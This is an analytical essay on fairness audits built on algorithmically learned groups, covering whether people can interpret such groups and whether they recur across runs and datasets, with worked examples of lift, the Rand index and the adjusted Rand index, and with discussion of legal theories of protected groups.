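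Clustering high-risk ratings provides no evidence on that question. DUO's random checks in 2014 and 2017 provide some, although they covered only 387 and 293 students. Algorithm Audit's first report concluded that the samples gave too little support for using education or age as criteria, but some support for using distance. The whole process found misuse in 38.9% of cases, compared with 3.6% in the 2014 random checks. But the higher rate also reflects choices staff made by hand, so it doesn't show that each criterion was necessary. According to the trade publication Computable, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the criteria had no objective justification and that DUO's use of the algorithm was unlawful.

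The DUO case also can't show whether a cluster would have prompted anyone to investigate. Journalists' reports about the lawyers' clients led to the request for official statistics, and the clustering came only after people already suspected that migration background played a role. An auditor without that suspicion would have had to decide whether a high rate among vocational students living near their parents indicated discrimination or the rule working as DUO intended.

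## Whether people can understand the learned groups

Suppose an audit finds that a bank approves 30% of applicants in one learned group and 60% in another. Before anyone can act on this, they need to know who is in the first group. This raises three questions: whether someone can state the rule that assigns people to the group, whether someone can describe its members after the group has been learned, and whether that description identifies people there is an ethical or legal reason to protect.

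A partition may have a rule that people can state, groups whose members have something recognizable in common, or groups with a claim to protection, but having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A bank could state the rule "applicants whose account number ends in 7" exactly, but those applicants would have nothing else in common and no special claim to protection. A neural network might use a rule that nobody can read and still put nearly all women in one group, which anyone could describe and which the law already protects.

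### Stating the rule

Intervals are the easiest rules to state. FairGroups defines each group as a range of skin tones, so the rule also describes the members. In a decision tree, each path is a list of conditions, such as "female, immigrant and unmarried". Trees become harder to read as the paths get longer, or when one group combines many paths.

A cluster centre describes only a typical member, so the group is harder to understand than the centre suggests. Whether a person belongs to the cluster also depends on the other centres. With two k-means centres, the rule compares a weighted sum of all the features with a threshold, so one extreme value can decide which cluster a person is in.

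DAFH's group classifier is a neural network. Anyone with its parameters can calculate an applicant's group exactly, but they could not give the applicant a simple reason for it. The max-disparity search only lists who is in each group, so it provides no rule for assigning new people.

*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) distinguishes two reasons why people may not understand a group. The features may mean nothing to a person, as with single pixels or mouse movements. Or people may recognize the features but not understand the boundary, as when an algorithm clusters social media users by how often they use certain words. The clusters of skin images described earlier have both problems, because nobody can say what a single number in an image embedding stands for. DAFH uses ordinary records, so only its boundary is hard to understand.

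### Describing DAFH's groups

Cai and colleagues tried to describe the two groups that DAFH learned on Arrest, the COMPAS dataset on reoffending, by dividing people into 12 subgroups by race (white or non-white), sex and age (three bands). Non-white men under 45 made up a much larger share of one group, and non-white women aged 25 to 45 made up a much larger share of the other. The groups therefore differed by a combination of race, sex and age. Cai and colleagues removed the sensitive attributes from DAFH's inputs, but race is the only one they name for this dataset. If sex and age remained in the inputs, DAFH could have used them directly.

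They then tested the description by building groups from it. They put all non-white men under 45 in one group and all non-white women aged 25 to 45 in the other, assigned everyone else at random, and trained a logistic regression for each group. The table compares this manual partition with a split by race and with DAFH, giving averages and standard deviations over five random train-test splits. The last column is the no-harm score minus the accuracy, which equals the share of people every classifier misclassified.

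| | No-harm score | Accuracy | Every classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by race | 78.60% ± 1.54 | 62.01% ± 1.43 | 16.59% |
| Manual partition | 81.39% ± 2.39 | 62.54% ± 1.70 | 18.85% |
| DAFH | 85.72% ± 1.14 | 64.72% ± 1.12 | 21.00% |

The accuracy figures hardly support Cai and colleagues' conclusion that one sensitive attribute misses differences that the combination captures. The manual partition was only 0.53 percentage points more accurate than the partition by race, or about ten people in a test set of 1,800, and accuracy varied by more than that from one split of the data to the next. In the main comparison, the pooled classifier was right 63.84% of the time, so both ways of dividing people by hand probably did worse than not dividing them.

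The no-harm score rose by 2.79 points, which is more than either standard deviation. If the two sets of five results were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 1.3 points. Only 0.53 points of the increase come from more correct predictions, and the other 2.26 come from more people whom every classifier got wrong.

The random placement could have raised the no-harm score even if the description is useless. It affects all white people, non-white men over 45, and non-white women under 25 or over 45. Both classifiers learn from a random sample of these people, which makes the classifiers more alike. When the classifiers agree more often, fewer people would do better by switching, so the score rises. Cai and colleagues could have checked this by placing everyone at random and calculating the score again.

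Random placement could also make the description look worse than it is, because the manual partition discards any useful separation DAFH made among white defendants. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference between DAFH and the manual partition comes from describing the named subgroups poorly and how much comes from not describing anyone else.

### Feature scores for the student groups

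*Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (KM and Jain, 2026) developed the max-disparity partition and used two methods to explain the groups it found among 2,000 students. The paper calls the group with the higher average loss the minority and the other the majority.

Their feature scores come from running PCA separately on each group. Each direction that PCA finds is a weighted mixture of features. If $v_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $i$ in direction $j$, with the squared weights in each direction adding up to 1, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance along that direction, the score is

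$$s(f_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j\,v_{ij}^2$$

Suppose PCA keeps two directions with variances of 3 and 1, and a feature's squared weights in them are 0.5 and 0.2. The feature's score is (0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) / (3 + 1) = 42.5%.

On average over 30 runs, the highest scores in the minority group were 18.3% for application order (where the course ranked among a student's choices), 16.9% for the course itself and 7.3% for gender. In the majority group, daytime or evening attendance scored highest at 33.9%, and gender scored only 2.3%.

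These scores describe variation within a group, so they don't show who is in it. In ordinary PCA, which measures variation around the group's average, a feature that is the same for every member scores zero. If the minority were all women, gender would score zero, even though it would be the group's most obvious trait. A high score for gender may just mean that the group contains many men and many women.

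### Association rules and lift

The other method looks for association rules, which have the form "students with these characteristics tend to be in this group". KM and Jain used one or two characteristics at a time and ranked the rules by lift:

$$\text{lift}(X\Rightarrow Y)=\frac{P(Y\mid X)}{P(Y)}$$

Here $X$ is the description and $Y$ is membership of the group. A lift of 1 means that people who match the description are as likely as anyone else to be in the group. In the run described earlier, 742 of the 2,000 students (37.1%) were in the minority. If 200 students match a description and 100 of them are in the minority, the lift is 0.50/0.371 = 1.35. The other 642 members of the minority don't match the description.

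KM and Jain counted how many of the 30 runs had each feature among their leading single-feature rules.

| Feature | Score in the minority group | Runs with a leading rule for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Application order | 18.3% | not listed |
| Course | 16.9% | 29 |
| Gender | 7.3% | 1 |
| Day or evening attendance | 6.9% | 1 |
| Inflation rate | 4.0% | 21 |
| First-semester grade | 2.9% | 23 |

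KM and Jain emphasise that the two methods agree, which is true for the course. But the methods differ on gender, which has the third-highest score but appears as a leading rule in only one run, and on first-semester grades, which have a low score but appear in 23. These results are compatible because the scores measure variation among members, while the rules measure whether a characteristic helps to predict membership.

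Gender appears more often in pairs than alone. It formed a leading rule for the minority in 10 runs when paired with the course, and in 11 runs when paired with the number of second-semester units a student had enrolled in. A characteristic can matter in a pair without mattering alone. Suppose two courses each have 100 men and 100 women, and the minority contains 60 women and 20 men from the first course, and 20 women and 60 men from the second. Being a woman has a lift of 1, because 40% of women and 40% of all students are in the minority. Being a woman on the first course has a lift of 1.5, because 60% of those women are in the minority.

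The published rules list features but mostly omit their values, so readers can't tell which courses mark out the minority, or whether the pairs involve men or women. The value can probably be inferred for attendance, which was a leading single-feature rule for the majority in 29 of the 30 runs. Daytime students make up 90.4% of the sample, so no rule about them alone can have a lift above 1/0.904, or about 1.11. A high-lift rule about attendance therefore probably concerns evening students.

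If the rule is about evening students, the interpretation would change. KM and Jain treat attendance as a possible sign of being a working student and suggest that proxies for socioeconomic disadvantage drive the disparity, but evening students would then tend to be in the group with the lower loss. The losses reported for the split by attendance also suggest this, though they are unreliable for the reasons given earlier.

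Similar caution applies to the rules about inflation, which may only identify enrolment years, because national inflation is presumably the same for everyone who enrolled in a given year. These rules may therefore not support KM and Jain's suggestion that the minority is partly distinguished by its sensitivity to the economy.

### When a description fits the average but not the members

The strongest pair of characteristics for the minority had a lift of 1.54. With a minority of 37.1%, about 57% of the students who match that description are in the group and 43% are not. For the weakest of the listed pairs, with a lift of 1.21, most matching students are in the other group. (These conversions are rough, because group sizes differ between runs.)

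The rules for the majority had higher lifts, up to 1.62, which KM and Jain take as a sign of tighter patterns. But lifts are hard to compare between groups of different sizes, because a perfect rule would have a lift of only 1.59 for a group with 62.9% of the students and 2.70 for the minority. Only the majority rules come close to their maximum, so the rules describe the minority less well, even though that is the group an auditor would most want to understand.

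Comparisons of averages have the same problem. Suppose two learned groups have 500 people each, and women make up 70% of the first and 50% of the second. The first is accurately described as "the group with more women", even though 150 of its members are men and 250 of the 600 women are in the other group. The worst-treated Dutch cluster is described in this way, as having a higher share of vocational students living near their parents.

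A cluster centre can even match no one in its cluster. Suppose three applicants form a cluster. The first is a young tenant with a long career, the second is a young homeowner with a short career, and the third is an older tenant with a short career. The k-modes centre is a young tenant with a short career, which matches none of them.

### Testing a description on held-out people

An auditor can test a description of the learned groups by using it to predict who belongs to each one. The auditor fixes the learned partition, sets some people aside, and writes a short description from the rest, for example as a tree with at most three conditions on any path. They then predict the group of each person they set aside and compare the prediction with the actual assignment. The max-disparity partition has no rule for assigning new people, so the auditor would run the search on everyone and hide some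 of the assignments while writing the description.

The result needs a baseline. Suppose the auditor sets aside 1,000 students, 371 of them in the minority, and the description matches 350 of the 1,000, including 200 from the minority.

| | In the minority | In the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the description | 200 | 150 |
| Doesn't match | 171 | 479 |

The description has a lift of 1.54, equal to the best in the study. It classifies 679 students (68%) correctly, but labelling everyone "majority" would be correct for 63%. It covers only 54% of the minority. An auditor should report this coverage along with the lift, because a rule can have a high lift and cover very few members.

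The same test would work for DAFH. Suppose the two named subgroups include half of all defendants and the description matches DAFH's group for 70% of them. Everyone else gets a random group, which would match half of the time if the manual groups are equally likely. The manual partition would then agree with DAFH's for only about 60% of defendants. Cai and colleagues don't report this rate of agreement.

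A description can score high on the test without preserving the disparity. Suppose a learned group contains 100 of 1,000 people, and the bank refused 20 of its members. If the description leaves out exactly those 20 and makes no other mistakes, it classifies 98% of people correctly, yet the bank refused nobody who matches it. The auditor should also recalculate the disparity using the people who match the description.

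HyFair, the method in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), includes a check of this second kind. HyFair looks for cases where changing only protected attributes, such as race and sex, makes a model produce many clearly different scores. It then creates thousands of similar cases, labels the 5% with the largest number of different scores as "high", and trains a decision tree to separate them from the rest. To test each path that leads to a "high" label, it generates cases that break the path's conditions, and it keeps the path as an explanation only if those cases have far fewer different scores on average.

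Akash and colleagues compared HyFair's explanations with those from LIME, a common method for explaining single predictions. HyFair did better on this kind of check in more than 78% of cases and always covered a larger range of inputs. The check is not fully independent, because the average for cases that meet the conditions comes from the same sample that trained the tree. HyFair also works only for models that use protected attributes as inputs, so a bank couldn't apply it to a model that leaves them out.

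### Groups that match no protected category

A description of a learned group can pass these tests even if discrimination law doesn't protect the group. Wachter calls such groups "algorithmic groups". Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers, and others have no description that a person would understand. She assumes they don't correlate with a protected group, because the law can treat a group that correlates with a protected one as a proxy for it.

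EU equality directives protect a closed list of grounds. Wachter cites rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to add obesity or chronic sickness as separate grounds. In the Parris case, a man challenged a pension rule that disadvantaged him because of both his age and his sexual orientation. The court held that the two could not form a new combined category if neither established discrimination by itself. Groups like DAFH's combine race, sex and age, so under that ruling a non-white man under 45 would have to show discrimination on at least one of the three grounds separately.

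Legal systems protect different characteristics. Quebec prohibits discrimination based on "social condition", so a learned group of mainly poor people might have a claim there even if it has no link to ethnicity or sex.

Wachter argues that algorithmic groups deserve protection even though they fail most of the usual tests for it. These groups generally have no history of oppression and no public stigma, and may exist too briefly to suffer lasting disadvantage. She bases her argument on the law's purpose, which is to let people plan their lives and access goods such as education, credit and housing. People need decision criteria that are stable, transparent, clearly connected to the decision and ethically acceptable to do this.

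Wachter's examples include Dutch insurers that charge more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, and lenders that consider how fast an applicant scrolls through a website. People can't plan around criteria they don't know about or can't control. She calls this "artificial immutability" because membership in such a group is in practice as hard to change as a characteristic someone is born with. She attributes it to opaque, vague or unstable criteria, to grouping that people can't see or choose, and to the lack of a social concept for the group. In her view, explaining the criteria would not be enough if people still had no control over them.

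This argument applies more directly when learned groups affect decisions than when they are used only to audit them. DAFH's group classifier assigns each applicant to a model, so an applicant could be denied a loan because of a boundary that nobody can explain. An auditor forms the groups after the decisions are made, so Wachter's concern would be with the criteria behind those decisions, whichever groups the auditor used.

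### Whether unfairness requires a socially meaningful group

Many legal theorists hold that discrimination requires a socially salient group. According to the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, as reported by Wachter, a group is socially salient only if people's perceived membership in it affects how others interact with them in many areas of life. Sophia Moreau, a legal philosopher, argues that harming a random collection of people may be wrong but is not wrongful discrimination in the legal sense. She gives people with bushy eyebrows as an example of a group without legal protection.

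This requirement would help auditors by ruling out most of the meaningless groups that a search for the largest disparity can return. But it could also rule out groups facing real injustices that nobody has noticed yet.

US law already makes one exception. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids employers and health insurers from discriminating by genetic information, although people with a genetic predisposition to a disease are not a traditionally stigmatised group. Wachter takes this example from Benjamin Eidelson, who rejects the salience requirement and would count hiring by eye colour as discrimination, whether or not it is wrongful. Tarunabh Khaitan keeps the requirement but interprets it more loosely. In his view, members need not know they belong to the group, but their disadvantage must be substantial and lasting. A difference in reconstruction error in one dataset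 would not meet that standard.

Philosophers disagree similarly about statistical measures of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden tests such measures on imaginary people whose only group is the room they are in. He assumes that fairness requires the same for rooms as for races. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue instead that past injustice can give people reasons to care about a model's unequal performance. If they are right, no one can tell whether a performance gap between two unnamed groups is unfair in this way without knowing who the members are and how society has treated them.

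The line between artificial and social groups is not always clear. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that being likely to study maths is part of what it means socially to be male, so an algorithm that uses a person's degree subject takes sex into account. On that view, the link between the minority group and certain courses in the student data may already be partly about gender. Others think that sex can be separated from the features that signal it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

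Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman offer a reason for concern that doesn't depend on social salience. Suppose the name Jamila has no connection to race or any other sensitive attribute, but a lender's model refuses everyone with that name because a few Jamilas happened to default in its training data. They argue that this arbitrariness is not a moral problem in itself but becomes one if every lender uses the same model, or trains on the same data, so that Jamila can't borrow from anyone. An auditor would need decisions from several lenders to find out whether a learned group is shut out in this way.

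## Whether the same groups return on new runs and new data

Suppose an audit puts a bank's applicant in the worse-treated of two learned groups on Monday, then puts her in the other group on Tuesday because the program started from different random numbers. The bank could still report a disparity, but it couldn't say who had suffered it. If it changed its decisions group by group, the random start would determine who benefited.

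Researchers use words like "stable" and "robust" for four different claims:

- The same people end up together when the method runs again on the same data.
- A partition learned from one dataset works on another. For example, boundaries learned from last year's applicants still separate high approval rates from low ones this year.
- Partitions learned separately from two datasets agree. To check this, the bank would learn one partition from each year's applicants, then apply both to the same people.
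- The method gets good results on several datasets.

Good results on several datasets don't show whether the groups are stable, because a method could do equally well with different groups each time. KM and Jain, for example, repeated their search for the largest disparity on credit card and diabetes data, but compared only its size. Those datasets contain different people and features, so the student groups could not have reappeared in them.

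### Measuring agreement between two partitions

Suppose two runs each divide ten applicants into two groups of five. The first run puts applicants 1 to 5 in one group and 6 to 10 in the other. The second run does the same, except that applicants 5 and 6 swap groups.

The Jaccard index of two sets of people is the number in both divided by the number in at least one. The first group contains applicants 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one run and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 in the other, so the index is 4/6, or 0.67. Group numbers are arbitrary, so a researcher must match the groups between runs before computing the index. *Assigning Confidence* (2026) chooses the matching that puts the most people in corresponding groups.

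The Rand index needs no matching, because it counts pairs of people. Ten applicants make 45 pairs.

| | Together in run 2 | Apart in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Together in run 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Apart in run 1 | 8 | 17 |

The two runs agree on 12 + 17 = 29 of the 45 pairs, so the Rand index is 29/45, or 0.64. Some studies instead calculate a Jaccard index over pairs, which ignores the 17 pairs that are apart in both runs and here equals 12/28, or 0.43. A reader who sees only "Jaccard similarity" can't tell whether these runs would score 0.67 or 0.43.

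All of these indices are well above zero even when the groups are random. If two runs independently assign people at random to $k$ equal groups, the expected Rand index is

$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^2+\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^2$$

If two runs assigned examples to equal-sized groups independently at random, their expected Rand index would be 0.50 for two groups, 0.72 for six and 0.88 for fifteen. With many groups, most pairs of examples are in different groups in both runs, and the Rand index counts each of these pairs as an agreement.

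The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this. *Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026), a study of how visitors move around theme parks, gives the formula in terms of pair counts, which is equivalent to

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{\text{Rand}-E[\text{Rand}]}{1-E[\text{Rand}]}$$

where $E[\text{Rand}]$ is the average Rand index after shuffling people at random among groups of the same sizes. Identical partitions score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. For the ten applicants, $E[\text{Rand}]$ is 0.506 and the ARI is (0.644 − 0.506)/(1 − 0.506) = 0.28, even though eight of the ten stayed where they were.

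### Thirty runs on the same students

KM and Jain ran their search 30 times on the same 2,000 students, each time starting with different randomly chosen members. They matched the groups and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of runs. Most values fell between 0.53 and 0.64, with a centre of 0.55. They conclude that the algorithm finds broadly consistent partitions.

This is less impressive when compared with chance. Two random groups that each contain a share $p$ of the students have an expected Jaccard index of about $p/(2-p)$. In the only run for which KM and Jain report group sizes, the groups had 1,258 and 742 students. Two random groups of 1,258 would share about 791 members and have a Jaccard index of about 0.46.

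If every run had these group sizes and the Jaccard index is for the larger group, a value of 0.55 would mean that two runs share about 893 members of that group. The runs would then agree on the group assignment of about 64% of all students, compared with 53% by chance, and the ARI would be only 0.07. At the top of the range, a Jaccard index of 0.64 would correspond to an ARI of about 0.20.

The group sizes may have been different in the other runs, which would change the baseline. If each random group had half of the students, the expected Jaccard index would be 0.33, and 0.55 would be clearly better than chance. If the larger group had 70% of the students, the baseline would be 0.54, and 0.55 would be barely above chance. The sizes must have varied at least slightly, because the majority group's highest lift of 1.62 is impossible for a group with 1,258 of the 2,000 students.

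Within each run, the Jaccard index was above 0.99 between consecutive rounds and above 0.80 between the first and last of the 15 rounds. This shows that the search settles on stable groups, but these can differ from run to run. The final groups resembled the early groups of their own run more than they resembled the final groups of other runs, so the random start seems to have had a lasting effect.

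Simulated annealing, the slower alternative search, gave groups of 1,555 and 445. Based on the group sizes alone, it must have put at least 297 students in a different group than the greedy search did. KM and Jain write that they compared the two searches by Jaccard similarity, but they don't report the result.

None of these comparisons used a new sample. The original dataset has 4,425 students, so KM and Jain could draw a second random sample of 2,000, which would share about 900 students with the first. They could then check whether the shared students fell into the same groups.

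### A steady explanation with changing members

The descriptions of the groups varied much less between runs than their membership did. Attendance time was a leading rule for the majority group in 29 of the 30 runs, and course was a leading rule for the minority group, also in 29. KM and Jain take this as a sign of stable structure.

Both results are possible because a rule can reliably predict the group of a few people without predicting the group of the rest. Suppose every run puts all 192 evening students in the majority group, then fills the remaining 1,066 places at random from the 1,808 daytime students. Attendance would be a leading rule in every run, but the majority groups from two runs would have a Jaccard index of about 0.48, barely above the 0.46 expected by chance.

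The published rules mostly omit the features' values, so rules based on course could have selected nursing students in some runs and management students in others. A university could reasonably conclude from the 30 runs that attendance deserves a closer look, but it could not treat the group found in any single run as a list of disadvantaged students.

### Skin-tone boundaries from two photo collections

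FairGroups, which divides skin tone into ranges with different outcome rates, gives much better agreement. Shilova and colleagues learned one set of boundaries from CelebA and another from FFHQ, then applied both to the 26,906 FFHQ faces. The last two columns below are rough because they assume groups of equal size.

| Groups | Measure of skin tone | Rand index | Expected by chance | Approximate ARI |
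|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lightness | 0.945 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Four | Lightness and hue | 0.883 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Six | Typology angle | 0.921 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With two groups, a pair of faces counts as a disagreement only if exactly one of them changes group. A Rand index of 0.945 therefore means about 3% of the faces, or roughly 760, changed groups. The Rand index is higher with six groups than with four, but after correcting for chance, the two partitions are about equally stable.

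Part of this agreement comes from requiring each group to be an unbroken range of skin tones. If the faces were ordered by skin tone and both sets of five boundaries were placed at random, the average Rand index would be about 0.76, which is still well below 0.921.

The boundaries learned on CelebA also did nearly as well by FairGroups' own score when applied to FFHQ as boundaries learned on FFHQ (0.090 against 0.093 with six groups, and 0.102 against 0.105 with four).

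But only the faces changed between the two datasets. The CelebA model produced the outcomes for both, and the same algorithm estimated skin tone. Shilova and colleagues therefore claim stability only for a given model. A bank that replaced its scoring model, or a company that measured skin tone with another camera, could get different boundaries.

The test on artificial data with five known levels of discrimination has the same limit. FairGroups had a Rand index of 0.99 with the true groups when people were spread evenly over the range, and 0.97 when most were near the middle. For the faster k-means version, the index fell from 0.972 to 0.804.

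This shows that FairGroups can find the same boundaries in a population with a different mix of skin tones. But the link between skin tone and outcome was identical in both populations, and the outcome rate jumped by 20 percentage points at each true boundary. If the rate rose gradually, there would be no sharp boundary to recover, and small changes in the data could shift the boundaries FairGroups finds by more.

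Stability also doesn't show that a partition is good. The Fitzpatrick categories have a Rand index of 1 between the two collections because their boundaries are fixed, yet they captured less of the disparity.

### Clusters that depend on the image model

Methods that cluster images first use a model to turn each image into numbers, and the groups depend on the model. Masroor and colleagues tried four such models with LHCF, their method of equalising results across clusters, on the HAM10000 skin images. A statistical criterion set the number of clusters at seven with ResNet18, six with MedCLIP, ten with CLIP and five with DINOv2. The ten CLIP clusters could still be subdivisions of the five DINOv2 clusters.

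The choice of image encoder also affected the results for recorded groups. ResNet18 and MedCLIP had the highest overall AUC. With CLIP and DINOv2, the worst-served group did worse and the gaps between groups were larger, especially when groups combined sex and age. With ResNet18, forcing three, five or nine clusters instead of seven also tended to make results worse.

Masroor and colleagues nevertheless describe LHCF as robust to design choices. The criterion did select a good number of clusters for ResNet18 without demographic labels, but it doesn't select the image model, and a hospital without those labels couldn't tell which model gave the smallest gaps. Masroor and colleagues don't report how often two runs put the same images together, and they plan to make LHCF more reproducible by stabilising the clustering.

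*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* comes closer to testing whether the same groups return on new runs. It divides medical images into 15 subgroups using features from an outside image model together with the predictions of the diagnostic model under audit. It repeats this with different random seeds and gives each image the average accuracy of its subgroups across runs. For example, an image in a subgroup with 60% accuracy in one run and 90% in another gets 75%.

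Averaging over runs avoids having to match 15 subgroups between them. A very low average shows that an image was repeatedly in badly served subgroups. But an image with a middling average may have stayed in a middling subgroup or moved between good and bad ones. The paper describes its results as consistent across random seeds, but it gives no index of how closely subgroup membership agrees between runs, and it leaves further work on robustness to the future.

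A follow-up by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, shows how the subgroups change with the image model. They audited a model that detects an enlarged heart in 22,281 chest X-rays. They formed 15 subgroups with CLIP, trained on general images, and another 15 with BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical ones.

| | CLIP | BiomedCLIP |
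|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 0.61, positive predictions | 0.61, positive predictions |
| Second-lowest accuracy | 0.76, includes pacemakers | 0.73, includes pacemakers |
| Subgroups linked to lung disease | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Subgroup highlighted for missed diagnoses | Men with a high body mass index | Older patients |

The lowest accuracy was the same because both clusterings used the diagnostic model's predictions, which don't change with the image model used for clustering. In this subgroup, the diagnostic model predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone, so its accuracy is close to the share of these patients who have one, which was about 61% in the CLIP version.

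The pacemaker subgroup is better evidence that a finding can recur. Pacemakers are visible in the images, and both image models led to a poorly served subgroup in which they were unusually common. But only 200 of the test images had pacemaker labels, so this description is based on a small sample.

The last row matters most for patients. The diagnostic model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in the CLIP subgroup of men with a high body mass index, and 17% in the BiomedCLIP subgroup of older patients. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors assess such patients themselves. A hospital that used only one of the two image models would therefore send different people for manual review depending on which model it chose. Bissoto and colleagues propose combining several image models to find more varied subgroups.

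### Good scores from groups that may not return

Cai and colleagues report how much DAFH's scores varied across their five random splits of each dataset. On Adult, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.43 points. They don't report whether the five resulting group classifiers grouped the same people together, or whether the mix of race, sex and age they found in the Arrest groups appeared in every split.

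The two-group form of DAFH's objective, described earlier, gives a reason to doubt that the same groups would return on new runs. A person adds 0 to the objective in either group if both classifiers are right about them, and −2 in either group if both are wrong. Apart from the penalty for uneven groups, moving someone on whom the classifiers agree to the other group therefore doesn't change the objective. Different runs could put these people in different groups with no effect on accuracy.

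Checking whether the same groups return would be easy, because a DAFH group classifier can assign anybody to a group. Cai and colleagues could apply all five classifiers to the whole dataset and calculate the ARI for each of the ten pairs. Retraining on one split with new random starts would show how much of any disagreement came from the start and how much from the data.

An experiment in *EQPO* (Dai, Dai et al., 2025) shows that groups can improve results without being meaningful. EQPO trains a language model to diagnose disease from medical images. The model writes several answers to each question and gets a reward for each correct one. K-means then groups the questions by their rewards, and training gives more weight to small or difficult groups.

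Dai and colleagues compared clusters based on rewards with random clusters and with no clusters. They measured the largest gap between demographic groups in F1, which combines the share of disease cases the model finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are right. The gap was 0.092 without clusters, 0.081 with random clusters and 0.072 with clusters based on rewards. Random clusters thus achieved about half of the reduction, although they contain no information about the patients and would not return on another run.

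Dai and colleagues also describe their reward-based clusters as stable. At the end of training, the Jaccard index over pairs averaged 0.98 between one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and the next. The index was 1 on six of the seven datasets and 0.86 on CheXpert. Like KM and Jain's comparison of consecutive rounds, this covers a single run. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so they should give similar rewards and therefore similar clusters, but a new run might still produce different ones.

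Even within that run, the stable clusters matched the recorded demographic groups only weakly, with an average ARI of 0.109. Some demographic differences between clusters were still large. In the mammography data, patients over 75 made up 33% of one cluster and 3% of the other.

### Separating the random start from the data

Studies outside fairness research offer better models for such tests. *PASM* (2026) looks for groups of people who respond differently to hurricane warnings. It first changed only the random seed across 20 runs, which gave an average ARI of 0.876, and then changed both the seed and the training sample in another 10 runs. This order is useful because instability on fixed data can only come from the algorithm, while instability that appears only with new samples suggests too few people or no clear groups.

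*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts players of a cooperation game into six clusters, then repeats the clustering on 100 random subsamples. On average, players returned to their original cluster in 29.9% of the repetitions. The study concludes that the clusters are robust because random assignment would give 16.7%, but that chance figure would be higher if the clusters were unequal in size. Even if the result is better than chance, a lender could hardly base anyone's treatment on clusters that players fail to return to 70% of the time.

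Stable groups can still fail to reflect the attribute an auditor cares about. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) divides online learners into five groups and finds an average ARI of 0.984 between resampled data and the full data. As the title indicates, these groups reflect learners' engagement rather than their mastery of the material. A bank's clusters could be just as stable but reflect income when the auditor is concerned about ethnicity.

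The same study found that a finer division into eight groups was reproducible (ARI 0.938), even though some groups were poorly separated. With enough data, an algorithm can divide a continuous population in nearly the same places each time, so stable groups don't prove that the population contains distinct types of people.

An average can also hide large differences between individuals. *Assigning Confidence* gives each person a score, the share of pairs of runs in which that person is in the same group both times. With 30 runs there are 435 pairs. A student who was in one group 24 times and in the other 6 times would be in the same group in 276 + 15 = 291 pairs, a score of 0.67. A student split evenly between the two groups would still score 0.48, so these scores need a chance baseline too.

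An auditor could use repeated runs to separate people who nearly always belong to the worst-treated group from those whose membership depends on the run. If the auditor then recalculated the disparity for the first set of people and it disappeared, the audit would have found no identifiable group to protect.
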